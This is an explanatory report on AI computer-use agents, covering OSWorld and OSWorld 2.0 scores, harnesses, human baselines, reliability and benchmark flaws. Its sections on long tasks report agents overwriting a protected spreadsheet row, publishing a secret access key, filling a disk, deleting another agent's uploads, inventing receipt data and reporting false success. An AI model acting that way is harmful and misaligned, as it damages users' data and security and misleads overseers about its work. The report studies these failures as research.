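# How AI agents are getting better at using computers: reinforcement learning, experience and forecasts

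## What is a computer-use agent, and what would it mean to match a person?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that completes tasks by operating software through its interface, repeatedly observing and acting. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent pursues it with mouse clicks, keystrokes and sometimes typed commands, in programs designed for people. A chatbot that explains how to merge two spreadsheets does not qualify, because the user still has to merge them. Sager, Meyer and colleagues draw this line between advice and execution in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*. A conventional automation script also carries out tasks, but a programmer has to write it for one program and one procedure. An agent that works from the screen needs no special connection to each program, so in principle it can use any program that a person can use with a mouse.

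Early research on computer-use agents relied mostly on trial-and-error learning. Most recent agents are built on large general models that read both text and images. From 2024 on, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered such agents as products. How close these agents have come to matching a person at using computers depends on what "matching" means, which is easier to define once readers know how the agents work and how researchers grade them.

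### The observe-and-act loop

Much of the field's evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *OSWORLD*. One of its tasks, which the research institute Epoch AI used as an example in a review of the benchmark, starts with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free program much like PowerPoint. The instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

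A run might start with software capturing the whole screen and sending the image to the model, together with the instruction. The model returns an action, written as a line or two of Python that moves the mouse or presses keys. The first action might click the thumbnail of the second-to-last slide. The software runs the code, captures the screen again and sends the new image, in which the thumbnail is now highlighted. The model then clicks the last thumbnail while holding Shift, presses Ctrl+C and then Ctrl+V, and receives new screenshots along the way. If the copies land in the wrong place, or a pop-up covers the panel, the agent can find out only from the next screenshot. Once the image shows two new slides at the end, the model outputs a special action, DONE. OSWorld's other special actions are WAIT and FAIL, which is for tasks that look impossible. The run stops at DONE, at FAIL or at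 a step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15 in their first experiments.

Some agents receive text instead of the image, or both. The text is usually the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen buttons, fields and labels that the operating system maintains for screen readers and similar aids.

In the standard vocabulary, the agent receives an *observation*, oₜ, at step t of this loop. This is only a partial view, because the screenshot shows the window in front, while the full state of the machine includes every file and every running process. The *policy* is the model regarded as a rule for choosing the next action. Sager and colleagues write its simplest form as aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, i), which means that the agent draws the action aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the current observation and the instruction i. Practical agents also carry some memory of earlier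 steps. Because the choice is usually random, the same agent can take different routes through the same task on different attempts. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁) and so on to the end.

*Grounding* is the step of turning an instruction such as "click the second-to-last thumbnail" into screen coordinates. This simple-sounding step has caused a lot of trouble. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) traced 23% of the errors made by an agent called GTA1 to poor grounding, which could add as many as 30 steps to a single task.

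The software around the model, called the *harness*, supplies tools, memory, prompts and step limits. Agent S2, another system that Abhyankar and colleagues analyzed, first looks up records of similar past tasks. Then, at every step, a large model plans, a small model does the grounding, and the large model checks the new screenshot to judge whether the action worked. GTA1's planner instead proposes several actions in parallel and a judge model selects one, with no review stage afterward. The choice of harness can change a score by more than ten points, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest reasoning setting through two harnesses and got 61.8% with one and 75.6% with the other. At the medium setting, the harness that had done worse scored higher.

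The agent sees only still screenshots, so it can't watch a dialog appear as a person would. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between action and screenshot from the usual two or three seconds to under 30 milliseconds. They expected faster runs, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra slowed from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds per task because screenshots now arrived before programs had finished redrawing. In one run, it opened a Save As dialog, received a screenshot without the dialog, and requested another one 5.8 seconds later.

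### Virtual machines, and how OSWorld grades a task

Researchers run almost all of this inside virtual machines, which are complete computers that exist as software on a larger host and have their own operating systems. An agent that deletes the wrong folder there harms nobody. A snapshot restores the machine to the same starting point for every run. Fair tests need this, and training needs it even more because it may involve a great many attempts at one task. One host can run several copies at once, without monitors. When the agent stops, a script can check the machine's files and settings directly instead of judging from the screen.

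*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes an OSWorld task as having three parts: an instruction, a snapshot of the machine, and a script that inspects the machine at the end. The benchmark has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, covering a web browser, office programs, email, a media player, a code editor, the image editor GIMP and the system's own tools. (Many papers report on 361 because XLANG's *OSWorld* project page allows evaluators to leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive.) To set up a task, the host restores the snapshot, loads and opens the task's files, and if necessary runs a few more commands, such as turning a presentation to page five. These extra commands let the agent start in the middle of somebody's work, as a human assistant usually would.

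After the agent stops, the system saves any unsaved work it needs and runs a script that scores the result from 0 to 1. For office tasks, the script mostly opens the finished file and compares it with a reference copy or checks particular properties. For a request to remove Amazon's tracking data, it reads the browser's cookies. For an email that the user wants drafted but not sent, it reads the recipients from the accessibility tree. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions for these checks. Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent gets credit for those by answering FAIL.

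Only the final state counts toward the score. Epoch AI points out that an agent isn't penalized for reaching it by an unexpected route, so one that duplicated the slides with a Python script would score as well as one that used the menus.

A *verifier* is a program or model that inspects the result of an attempt and decides whether the task was done. It can be used to train agents as well as score them. In *supervised fine-tuning*, which needs no verifier, developers collect trajectories from people or other models and train the agent to imitate them, so that given the same screen and instruction, it outputs the click the demonstrator made. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent makes its own attempts at the slides, the verifier marks each one, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. This can work without demonstrations, but it requires a verifier that developers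 can trust and tasks at which the agent sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there are no successful actions to reinforce.

### The human baseline

Xie and colleagues also gave the tasks to people, who completed 72.36% of them, with a median time of 111.94 seconds per task. The best agent at the time completed 12.24%. The human rate ranged only from about 70% to 75% across types of software, whereas the agents' rates varied widely.

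Agents that score above that 72.36% are now described as "above human level", but the participants who set it were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the programs, such as GIMP and LibreOffice, before. A significant number of tasks took them 15 minutes or more, and Epoch AI suspects that this was often because they were finding their way around an unfamiliar application. Yet when Abhyankar and colleagues wrote out by hand the minimal sequence of actions for every task, the median was six actions. Someone who uses the program every day would presumably be faster and more accurate.

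People would score higher than the 72% they managed if they had clearer instructions and better motivation, but the published data don't show how much higher. Xie and colleagues did not analyse why people failed the other 28% of tasks. Epoch AI assumes the causes were a mixture of ambiguous instructions, unmotivated people and invalid tasks. When it inspected a later version of the benchmark, it found serious errors in about 10% of tasks.

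Another problem is that the human baseline of 72.4% was measured on the original 2024 tasks. In July 2025 XLANG, the University of Hong Kong lab behind the benchmark, released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, with changes to most of the instructions and checking scripts. Aggarwal and colleagues cite developers' own reports of 78.7% to 86.1% on the corrected version and, as is common practice, compare them with the old baseline. But the students might also have done better on the corrected tasks. An agent that scores above 72.4% has done better than a group of newcomers did on the uncorrected tasks. That is an achievement, but a much smaller claim than being "better than people at using computers".

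### Five senses of matching a person

An agent can match people in at least five ways, and it can manage one without the others.

| Sense | What researchers measure | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Success on short tasks | Share of tasks of a few minutes completed | 72.36%, by students new to the programs |
| Success on long tasks | Share of long workflows completed in full, or average share of checkpoints met | OSWorld 2.0: median human time of about 1.6 hours |
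| Reliability over repeats | Share of tasks completed on every one of several attempts | None in OSWorld |
| Speed and cost | Time and money per task | Median of 111.94 seconds on OSWorld |
| Learning unfamiliar software | Success in a program new to the agent, and improvement with practice | Only a hint, from the students' results |

Short tasks should be considered separately from long ones because the chance of failure grows with each step. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and that any mistake makes it fail the task. It would complete a six-step task 94% of the time. One of OSWorld's longer tasks, grading a stack of multiple-choice exams, takes at least 104 steps, and the same agent would complete it only 35% of the time. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but models that perform equally well on short tasks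 can still differ widely on long ones. On a selection of 50 OSWorld tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Kimi K3, a model with openly published weights, matched GPT-6 Astra when both ran at high settings. They scored 28.5% and 75.0%, respectively, at the same settings on a selection from OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark of 108 long workflows that XLANG released in June 2026. All of these scores include partial credit.

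Someone who wants to hand over a weekly chore needs an agent that succeeds every time, and pass^k measures this kind of reliability. Researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The chance that k runs picked at random from those n all succeeded is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C counts combinations, and pass^k is the average of this over all tasks. With three successes in four runs, for instance, pass^2 for that task is 3/6, or one half. The more familiar pass@k gives credit if *any* of k runs succeeds, so it rises as k increases, while pass^k falls. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times.

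An average can hide this variation between runs. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two identical runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from the models' choices, two of three smaller models improved and the other got worse. Clearer instructions helped more, raising the share of tasks the GPT-5 agent solved in all three attempts from 45.4% to 57.6%. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the same measure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

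The newest result looks quite different. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on their 50 OSWorld tasks. It earned full marks on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and never on the remaining six. The failures were nearly as repeatable as the successes, so extra attempts gain almost nothing. This result covers one model on 50 short tasks in one harness, and the model may not be as consistent over an hour of work. It is unknown whether people are more consistent, because the OSWorld human baseline has no repeated-run figure.

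Computer-use agents were very slow in 2025. Abhyankar and colleagues cite one that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate should take a novice under 30 seconds. Even the leading agents used 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, and most of the delay came from calls to large models for planning and checking. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 90 seconds per task and scored 90.8%. At a higher effort setting it scored 91.6% in 127 seconds, with model charges of $0.71 per task, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched that score in almost the same time for $0.11. The students' median was 112 seconds. The comparison is loose because the agents' times are means over 50 tasks, the students' time is a median over 369, and the agents' scores include partial credit. The students were also newcomers, and a practised user who needs six clicks would probably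 still be faster on many of these tasks. The model charges don't include the time a person spends checking the work.

Learning unfamiliar software has the least evidence of the five. The students had never used the programs and still got most tasks right, so in a sense their 72.36% already measures learning on the spot. An agent's score on the same tasks does not clearly measure this, because Xie and colleagues drew the tasks from public forums, tutorials and help pages, and models trained on large amounts of web text have very likely read much of that material. A person also knows more about GIMP after an afternoon of using it, whereas a model with fixed weights retains nothing between runs unless the harness gives it notes, as Agent S2's does. A direct test would require a program that neither the agent nor the person had met in any form, and a record of how success changes between the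 first task and, say, the fiftieth. OSWorld restores the snapshot before every task and was not designed to measure that change.

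## How close are agents to people on short tasks and on long ones?

The best agents now score higher on short desktop tasks than the newcomers who set OSWorld's human baseline, but they still finish fewer than half of the workflows that take a skilled person an hour or two.

### Scores on short tasks

The table below gives the main steps in the OSWorld record, starting with the first tests by Xie and colleagues. Most of the later scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the results that XLANG has checked. OpenAI itself reported the scores for Operator, the agent it launched in January 2025, and for GPT-5.4, whose score LLM Stats lists as self-reported. "Model" here means a single model in a fairly plain harness, and "agent system" means a larger harness with added components, sometimes including several models.

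| Date | Agent | Type | Benchmark version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best agent in the first tests | Model | Original | 12.24% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Model | Original | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Model | Verified | 43.9% |
| August 2025 | CoAct-1 | Agent system | Verified | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | Verified | 62.9% |
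| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Agent system | Verified | 72.6% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Model | Verified | 75.0% |
| April 2026 | H Company's Holo3 | Model | Verified | 80.4% |
| May 2026 | Pointer with Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent system | Verified | 83.6% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Agent system | Verified | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Model | Verified | 86.0% |

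Scores from before and after July 2025 aren't on the same scale, because XLANG released the corrected tasks that month (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). XLANG ran OpenAI's computer-use-preview, a version of the model behind Operator, on the corrected tasks and got a best score of 31.3%, while OpenAI had announced 38.1% on the original ones. The corrected tasks may have been harder for that model, or OpenAI may have used a more favorable setup. The gap is much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic reported 61.4% and XLANG reported 62.9%.

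Part of the rise since 2024 comes from letting agents work longer. The first experiments stopped every run at 15 steps, and most recent ones allow 100. According to Yutori, Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But the models also improved under a fixed limit. At 15 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.1%, Sonnet 4 31.2% and Sonnet 4.5 42.9%. Whether extra steps help depends on the model, and Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with 100 steps than with 50.

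Agent systems have usually led the table, but they had advantages that the plain models lacked. All four systems listed above could write code as well as click, and Agent S3 also made ten attempts at each task and picked one. With Opus 4.5 and a single attempt per task, it averaged 66.0%. Repeated attempts are easy in a virtual machine but harder with a live email account, since most people have only one. A good harness still adds a lot without repeated attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside Pointer. These leads don't last long, though. Fable 5 alone scored higher in August than Pointer with Opus 4.7 had in May.

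Small differences between entries mean little, because XLANG ran most of them only once. Where it ran an agent several times, the standard deviation ranged from a few tenths of a point to about two points. Fable 5's score has some independent support, since Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, lists 85.0% from five runs by Anthropic.

In about a year, the best single model's failure rate on the corrected tasks fell from 56% to 14%. Little room for improvement is left, given that Epoch AI's review found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks. Whether agents can do people's computer work now depends mostly on how well they do much longer tasks.

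### How OSWorld 2.0 tests long work

XLANG built OSWorld 2.0 for this. The median human time of 1.6 hours on its 108 workflows is roughly 48 times the median on the original OSWorld, as Yuan and colleagues report in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Almost 70% of them should take a skilled user more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7, making one tool call at a time, needed an average of 318 calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original. (A tool call is a single action, such as a click or a typed command.)

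In one task, the user asks for help submitting a reimbursement claim in a fictional system called ExpenseFlow. The agent has to find the right account codes in the company's expense policy, which is already open on the screen. The receipts and e-tickets are in the user's email, the matching charges are on a banking site, and the employee's personal details appear only in an earlier expense report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so a careful agent would ask before submitting anything.

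To make this repeatable, Yuan and colleagues host 31 imitation websites, including email, banking and team chat. They fill the machine with records that could all belong to one user, inject messages at chosen moments, and have a language model play the user and answer questions from a fixed set of facts. Trained annotators designed about 90% of the tasks after studying tutorials and trying out the software. Only a few tasks came from interviews with working professionals, because the interviews were expensive to run. The tasks may therefore miss habits and shortcuts that only insiders know.

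Grading uses an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. For the expense claim, these might include having the right amount in the right field and the right documents attached. As on the original benchmark, only the final state counts. Scripts do most of the checking, while a language model judges matters such as whether an email is appropriate, which account for 11.53% of the total score. The *binary score* is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint, and the *partial score* is the average share of the credit it earns. Epoch AI charts the binary score and Steel.dev ranks agents by the partial score, so the same agent can have very different scores on the two sites.

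The evidence on human performance is weaker for long tasks than for short ones. The main results include no human success rate. During quality control, two people independently completed each task, and Yuan and colleagues removed or revised tasks that turned out to be infeasible or ambiguous. This shows that people can do the tasks, but not how often a typical office worker would meet all 27 checkpoints on a first attempt. A person who got one field wrong in an expense claim would also fail the binary test.

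### Results on long tasks

In the first round of tests, in June 2026, Yuan and colleagues gave each agent up to 500 steps per task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, and the three models from Chinese developers completed between 2.8% and 4.6%.

Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished any longer task.

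Opus 4.8's average partial score of 54.8% includes full credit on a fifth of the tasks. On the rest, it averaged about 43%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's average of about 42% on the tasks it failed. Opus 4.8's advantage came mostly from finishing more tasks. That matters a lot to users, because someone who receives a partly correct expense claim has to find the errors before using it.

The best run also cost about $72 per task, or about $350 per completed task. More steps alone didn't help much. *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, shows GPT-5.5 at 13% with 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7 did rise from 4.6% to 13% when its limit went from 150 to 300, but it gained only one more point after that.

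Newer models have done considerably better. The next table gives results that Snorkel AI and Steel.dev listed in late November 2026, with the June results for comparison.

| Agent | Binary score | Partial score | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% and 31.4% | 77.7% and 68.3% | Two entries at Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
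| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% and 32.0% | 69.6% and 66.9% | Snorkel AI's list and Meta's own report |
| Simular's Sai (agent system) | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | None listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None listed | 69.2% | Google, offline subset |

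The highest figure, 44.3% for Claude Opus 5, is uncertain. Snorkel AI lists two results for each of the model's five reasoning settings without explaining the difference, and the second result at the maximum setting is 31.4%. The difference may come from a change in the benchmark, since Steel.dev points out that the June and August 2026 releases differ in both tasks and grading. Opus 5 probably completes between 30% and 45% of tasks, and even the lower result is about 50% higher than the June record.

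Conditions differ in other ways. Most official baselines act only through the graphical interface, but the agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can also run shell commands inside the same virtual machine. *LongHorizon-Harness* also used Qwen 3.7-Plus to run the agent, simulate the user and do the part of the grading that needs a model. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to simulate the user and do that part of the grading.

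GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, not a completion rate, and it covers only the benchmark's offline tasks. Neither Snorkel AI nor Steel.dev lists a binary score for Astra, or any result for Claude Opus 5.5. The agents in the table with partial scores between 67% and 78% completed between 28% and 44% of tasks in full. If the offline tasks are about as hard as the others, Astra's completion rate is probably in that range too, but this is a guess from a handful of agents.

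Agents have also become faster and cheaper as they have completed more tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times, about 47% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is well under the human median of 1.6 hours, though a person would presumably have completed the task. Simular says its Sai agent costs $15.70 per task attempted, or about $56 per task completed.

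### How far compounding errors explain the gap

The simplest explanation for the gap is that long tasks have more steps at which an agent can fail. If any mistake ruins the task and mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it would complete a 30-step task 74% of the time and a 318-step task only 4% of the time. To complete the 318-step task half the time, it would need p = 0.5^(1/318), or about 99.8%, which means making one mistake in about 460 steps instead of one in 100.

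The calculation works surprisingly well for Claude Opus 4.7. Yuan and colleagues report scores of 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld for the frontier agents they tested. Over 30 steps, those scores imply a success rate of 99.2% to 99.4% per step. At that rate, an agent would complete between 8% and 14% of 318-step tasks. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% when it made one call at a time.

The same calculation works badly for Opus 4.8, so its good fit for Opus 4.7 may be luck. When Opus 4.8 made one call at a time, it needed only about 190 calls per task. Given its 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, it should have completed about 32% of the long tasks, but it completed 18.5%. When it could send several calls at once, it made 482 calls per task and completed slightly more of the tasks. An agent partly chooses how many steps to take, and it uses some of the extra steps to look around or check, so a longer run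 isn't always riskier.

The formula also leaves out repair. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and fixes 78% of those mistakes before they do any harm. It has roughly even odds of completing a 318-step task, the same as an agent that makes one mistake in 460 steps and fixes none. Catching errors can therefore be worth as much as avoiding them. Agents did very little repair in June. When Yuan and colleagues sorted each model's activity into categories, recovery and repair together made up less than 7% for every model. They expect more self-repair to bring large gains. That seems plausible, but the percentage alone can't show it, because an agent can't repair a mistake it hasn't noticed.

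The assumption of independent mistakes is probably the weakest. In repeated runs by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra mostly failed the same short tasks every time. If the failures were random slips, a second attempt would often have succeeded where the first had failed. For example, an agent that misunderstands the expense policy will get the claim wrong even if it clicks accurately.

### What goes wrong on long tasks

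Yuan and colleagues read trajectories from all the models they tested and concluded that the agents could usually carry out individual actions well enough but had more trouble keeping track of the whole task.

Some agents lost track of requirements stated plainly in the instructions, such as a file format or file-naming rule. Others missed information that arrived later. In a purchasing task, a chat message replaces one of the rules while the agent is working on another request, and a later message corrects the budget and vendor limits. The agents tended to stick to their existing plans. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval for one of the purchases.

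When information was missing, agents often guessed or went ahead without it. In one task, some of the financial evidence required for a visa form is missing, but the simulated user can supply it if asked. The weaker agents submitted an incomplete application. Only six of the 108 tasks test whether an agent asks at the right time, and only ten involve changes during the work, so the evidence about these two failures is limited.

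Agents also skipped checks. In the reimbursement task, an agent read the account codes, compared the claim with the bank charges and submitted it, in a sensible order. But the claim still had wrong fields and missing documents, and the agent never went back to check it. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and carried on without changing its plan.

Agents scored lowest on tasks with *hidden state*, meaning facts that matter to the task but appear neither in the instruction nor on the current screen. Examples are the employee details in the old expense report, which of forty items the agent has already handled, and which of two contradictory messages is current. Agents often keep such facts only in their own condensed reasoning, and details from the beginning can be lost over several hundred steps. A person would probably write them down. This weakness affects much more of the benchmark than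 the failure to ask questions does, since 43 tasks require the agent to infer unstated facts and 43 require it to track many items.

Other failures had little to do with length. In a hotel-booking task, a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot and works out where to click, but by then the button has moved. People close such pop-ups easily. Of the tasks that should take a skilled person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. These rounded percentages are consistent with a group of only nine tasks, so the exact shares mean little, but they suggest that human working time is an imperfect guide to what agents find difficult.

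An agent can also complete a task but do damage along the way. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site and published a secret access key with it. Another agent noticed that the machine had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. The benchmark reports such side effects separately from its scores, so even the binary score can overstate how much of the work would satisfy a user.

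These diagnoses concern models from the first half of 2026. Yuan and colleagues compare how the models work using one run per model, so they treat the comparisons as descriptive. Opus 5 must have overcome some of these failures to score as it does, but the published scores don't show which ones.

### Long repetitive work

Some long tasks are tedious but predictable, such as entering a stack of receipts or grading a class's exams. They seem ideal for an agent, because someone who can enter one receipt should be able to enter twenty. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) introduced 100 such tasks, most of which take a person about 50 to 200 steps. It scored individual fields, such as the date on a receipt, and whole subtasks, such as one receipt with every field correct.

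Five people who hadn't helped to build the benchmark did the same tasks under the same conditions as the agents. They got 88.4% of fields and 80.5% of subtasks right. The best agent, GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer-use tools, got 68.3% and 51.4%. Agent S2.5, an agent system running GPT-5, got only 23.4% of subtasks right. People got almost a fifth of the subtasks wrong, but the best agent got more than twice as many wrong. Getting a whole batch right is even harder for both people and agents.

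The gap was much wider when a task involved more applications. GPT-5.4's subtask score fell from 69.0% on tasks with two applications to 34.7% with three and 31.6% with four. The human score fell only from 82.6% with two applications to 76.5% with four. Agents in general had the most trouble with grading exams and filing insurance claims, which require comparing several documents.

Wu and colleagues found that many agents stopped before processing every item, or took the items in no particular order. In one run, Agent S2.5 clicked a prominent "Upload Receipt" button before opening any receipt. It then made up a date and an amount to fill in the form.

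Splitting a long task into short ones does not always help agents. Wu and colleagues added a coordinating program that gave each receipt or exam to a fresh agent as a separate job, and the subtask score of Agent S2.5 fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. In one case, the first four agents entered their receipts correctly, but the fifth wrongly decided that the uploaded files were mistakes and deleted them. It looked for the originals in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth agent found a form with all its numbers already filled in, assumed it only had to upload a file, and reported success. Each agent had a short task, but it had to start from whatever the previous one had left behind, without knowing what had gone wrong.

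Showing the agent how to do the work helped much more. Wu and colleagues recorded one person doing a few of the subtasks, stored the recording as a graph of linked steps, and gave the agent the relevant part at each point. This raised the subtask score from 25.3% to 41.2%. When they also used the coordinating program, the score was only 27.4%. They tested these remedies only on Agent S2.5 with GPT-5, and a stronger model might recover better from another agent's mistakes.

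## What do the scores measure besides skill with the interface?

An agent's score depends partly on how well it reads the screen and clicks. It also depends on how well the agent writes code and guesses what an instruction means, on the harness, and on how many attempts and how much time the testers allow. All of these can change from one test to the next, so a rise from 40% to 80% doesn't mean agents have become twice as good at operating a screen.

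### Epoch AI's audit of OSWorld

For Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, one author sorted every task in the benchmark and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. They found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. In one of these, LibreOffice Writer has frozen and the user wants to force it to quit from the command line. In a further 30% or so, a script can replace much of the clicking. In one of these, the user wants to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above it. Most people would do this inside the spreadsheet program, but an agent can find out which file is open and change it with a few lines of Python.

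Agents sometimes do this even when the harness gives them no coding tool. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages to collect contact details from documents into a spreadsheet. Epoch AI did not count how often this happens.

Better coding can therefore raise a score without any improvement at the screen. Suppose an agent completes 40% of tasks of every kind. A new version completes 90% of the 45% that a script can largely handle, and does no better on the rest. Its overall score rises to 62.5%. But scripting probably can't explain the newest scores. Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of OSWorld-Verified. Even if it got every scriptable task right, it must also have completed about three quarters of the others. (A better programmer might, of course, find ways to script tasks that Epoch AI thought needed the screen.)

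The serious errors, in about 10% of tasks, affect old and new agents alike, so they don't create a false trend as long as they stay in place. But they make small differences between top scores hard to interpret, and correcting them can raise later scores. One task asks for a price calculated from a table, and the stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI gets 25.27. Another asks for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", and the checking script fails any agent that doesn't set both times to noon. Some scripts are too lenient. When a user asks to zoom out "a little bit" from 260%, an agent passes even if it zooms out to an unreadable 10%.

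About 10% of tasks rely on live websites. The script that checks a hotel search on Tripadvisor looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. Such changes can hide progress as well as exaggerate it, since a better agent might fail a task that an older one passed.

XLANG has also changed about another 10% of the instructions since the big correction of July 2025. If the old wording made a task needlessly hard, the same agent would score higher today. The only clean way to compare an old agent with a new one is to rerun the old agent on the revised tasks, as XLANG did with OpenAI's computer-use-preview.

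Many instructions are still ambiguous. One is to "align the first textbox" on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two authors disagreed about whether a reasonable person could tell which was meant. They were surprised by how often guessing what was intended seemed to be the hardest part of a task, and they found that people who knew the conventions for slides or code had less trouble. An agent that guesses well is more useful, but it may be no better at operating the program. Epoch AI gives no firm estimate of how many tasks this affects.

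### Whether scripting should count

Typing commands is also a way of using a computer, which is a good reply to the complaint about scripting. Epoch AI itself considers the terminal tasks appropriate for a broad benchmark. A user who wants 100 blank cells filled in usually doesn't care whether the agent used the mouse, and a skilled person might well write a script too.

This seems a fair defence of the scores as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how an agent would do in a program that can only be used through its windows and buttons. Scripts also bypass the safeguards in a program's interface. For example, GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected row in the OSWorld 2.0 purchasing task while editing the spreadsheet's code directly.

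### The same model in three harnesses

To test how much a model's score depends on the tools around it, *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models 676 tasks in 25 macOS applications. Agents could complete the tasks by any route. The simplest of the three harnesses, or sets of tools, supplied only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Agent S3 could also run code and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling programs. OpenClaw added memory, web search and a library of *skills*, which are prewritten instructions for particular jobs, such as managing reminders from the command line.

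| Model and tasks | Screen control only | Agent S3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tasks with a recipe | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tasks without one | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, all tasks | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4, tasks with a recipe | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4, tasks without one | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |

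OpenClaw nearly doubled Opus 4.6's score but hardly changed GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 scored 19 points higher than Opus 4.6 with screen control alone, but 13 points lower in OpenClaw. The ranking of models in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking in another.

On tasks without a recipe, Opus 4.6 still completed 45.6% in OpenClaw and only 16.2% with screen control. Help Net Security's press account, *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents*, therefore overstates the result when it reports that OpenClaw's advantage disappeared completely on these tasks. The advantage that disappeared was OpenClaw's lead over Agent S3. Fu and colleagues report that five of eight models did worse in OpenClaw than with screen control on these tasks, but two of the five were InternVL models that scored zero on everything in OpenClaw because they couldn't produce commands in the format it requires.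 Two others lost only 0.6 and 2.5 points. GPT-5.4 was the only model that could use OpenClaw and still lost a lot.

The recipes also probably helped less than the scores suggest. In OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 fell from 89.4% on tasks with a recipe to 45.6% on tasks without one. Agent S3 uses no recipes, yet with the same model it fell from 84.3% to 48.8%, so the tasks without recipes must be harder anyway. The difference between the two falls suggests that recipes added about 8 points to Opus 4.6's score, and the same calculation gives about 13 points for GPT-5.4. These estimates are rough because the harnesses also differ in other ways. Most of the improvement in Opus 4.6 seems to come from something that OpenClaw and Agent S3 share. Fu and colleagues credit the way Agent S3 divides work among several components, but Agent S3 can also run code, and their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

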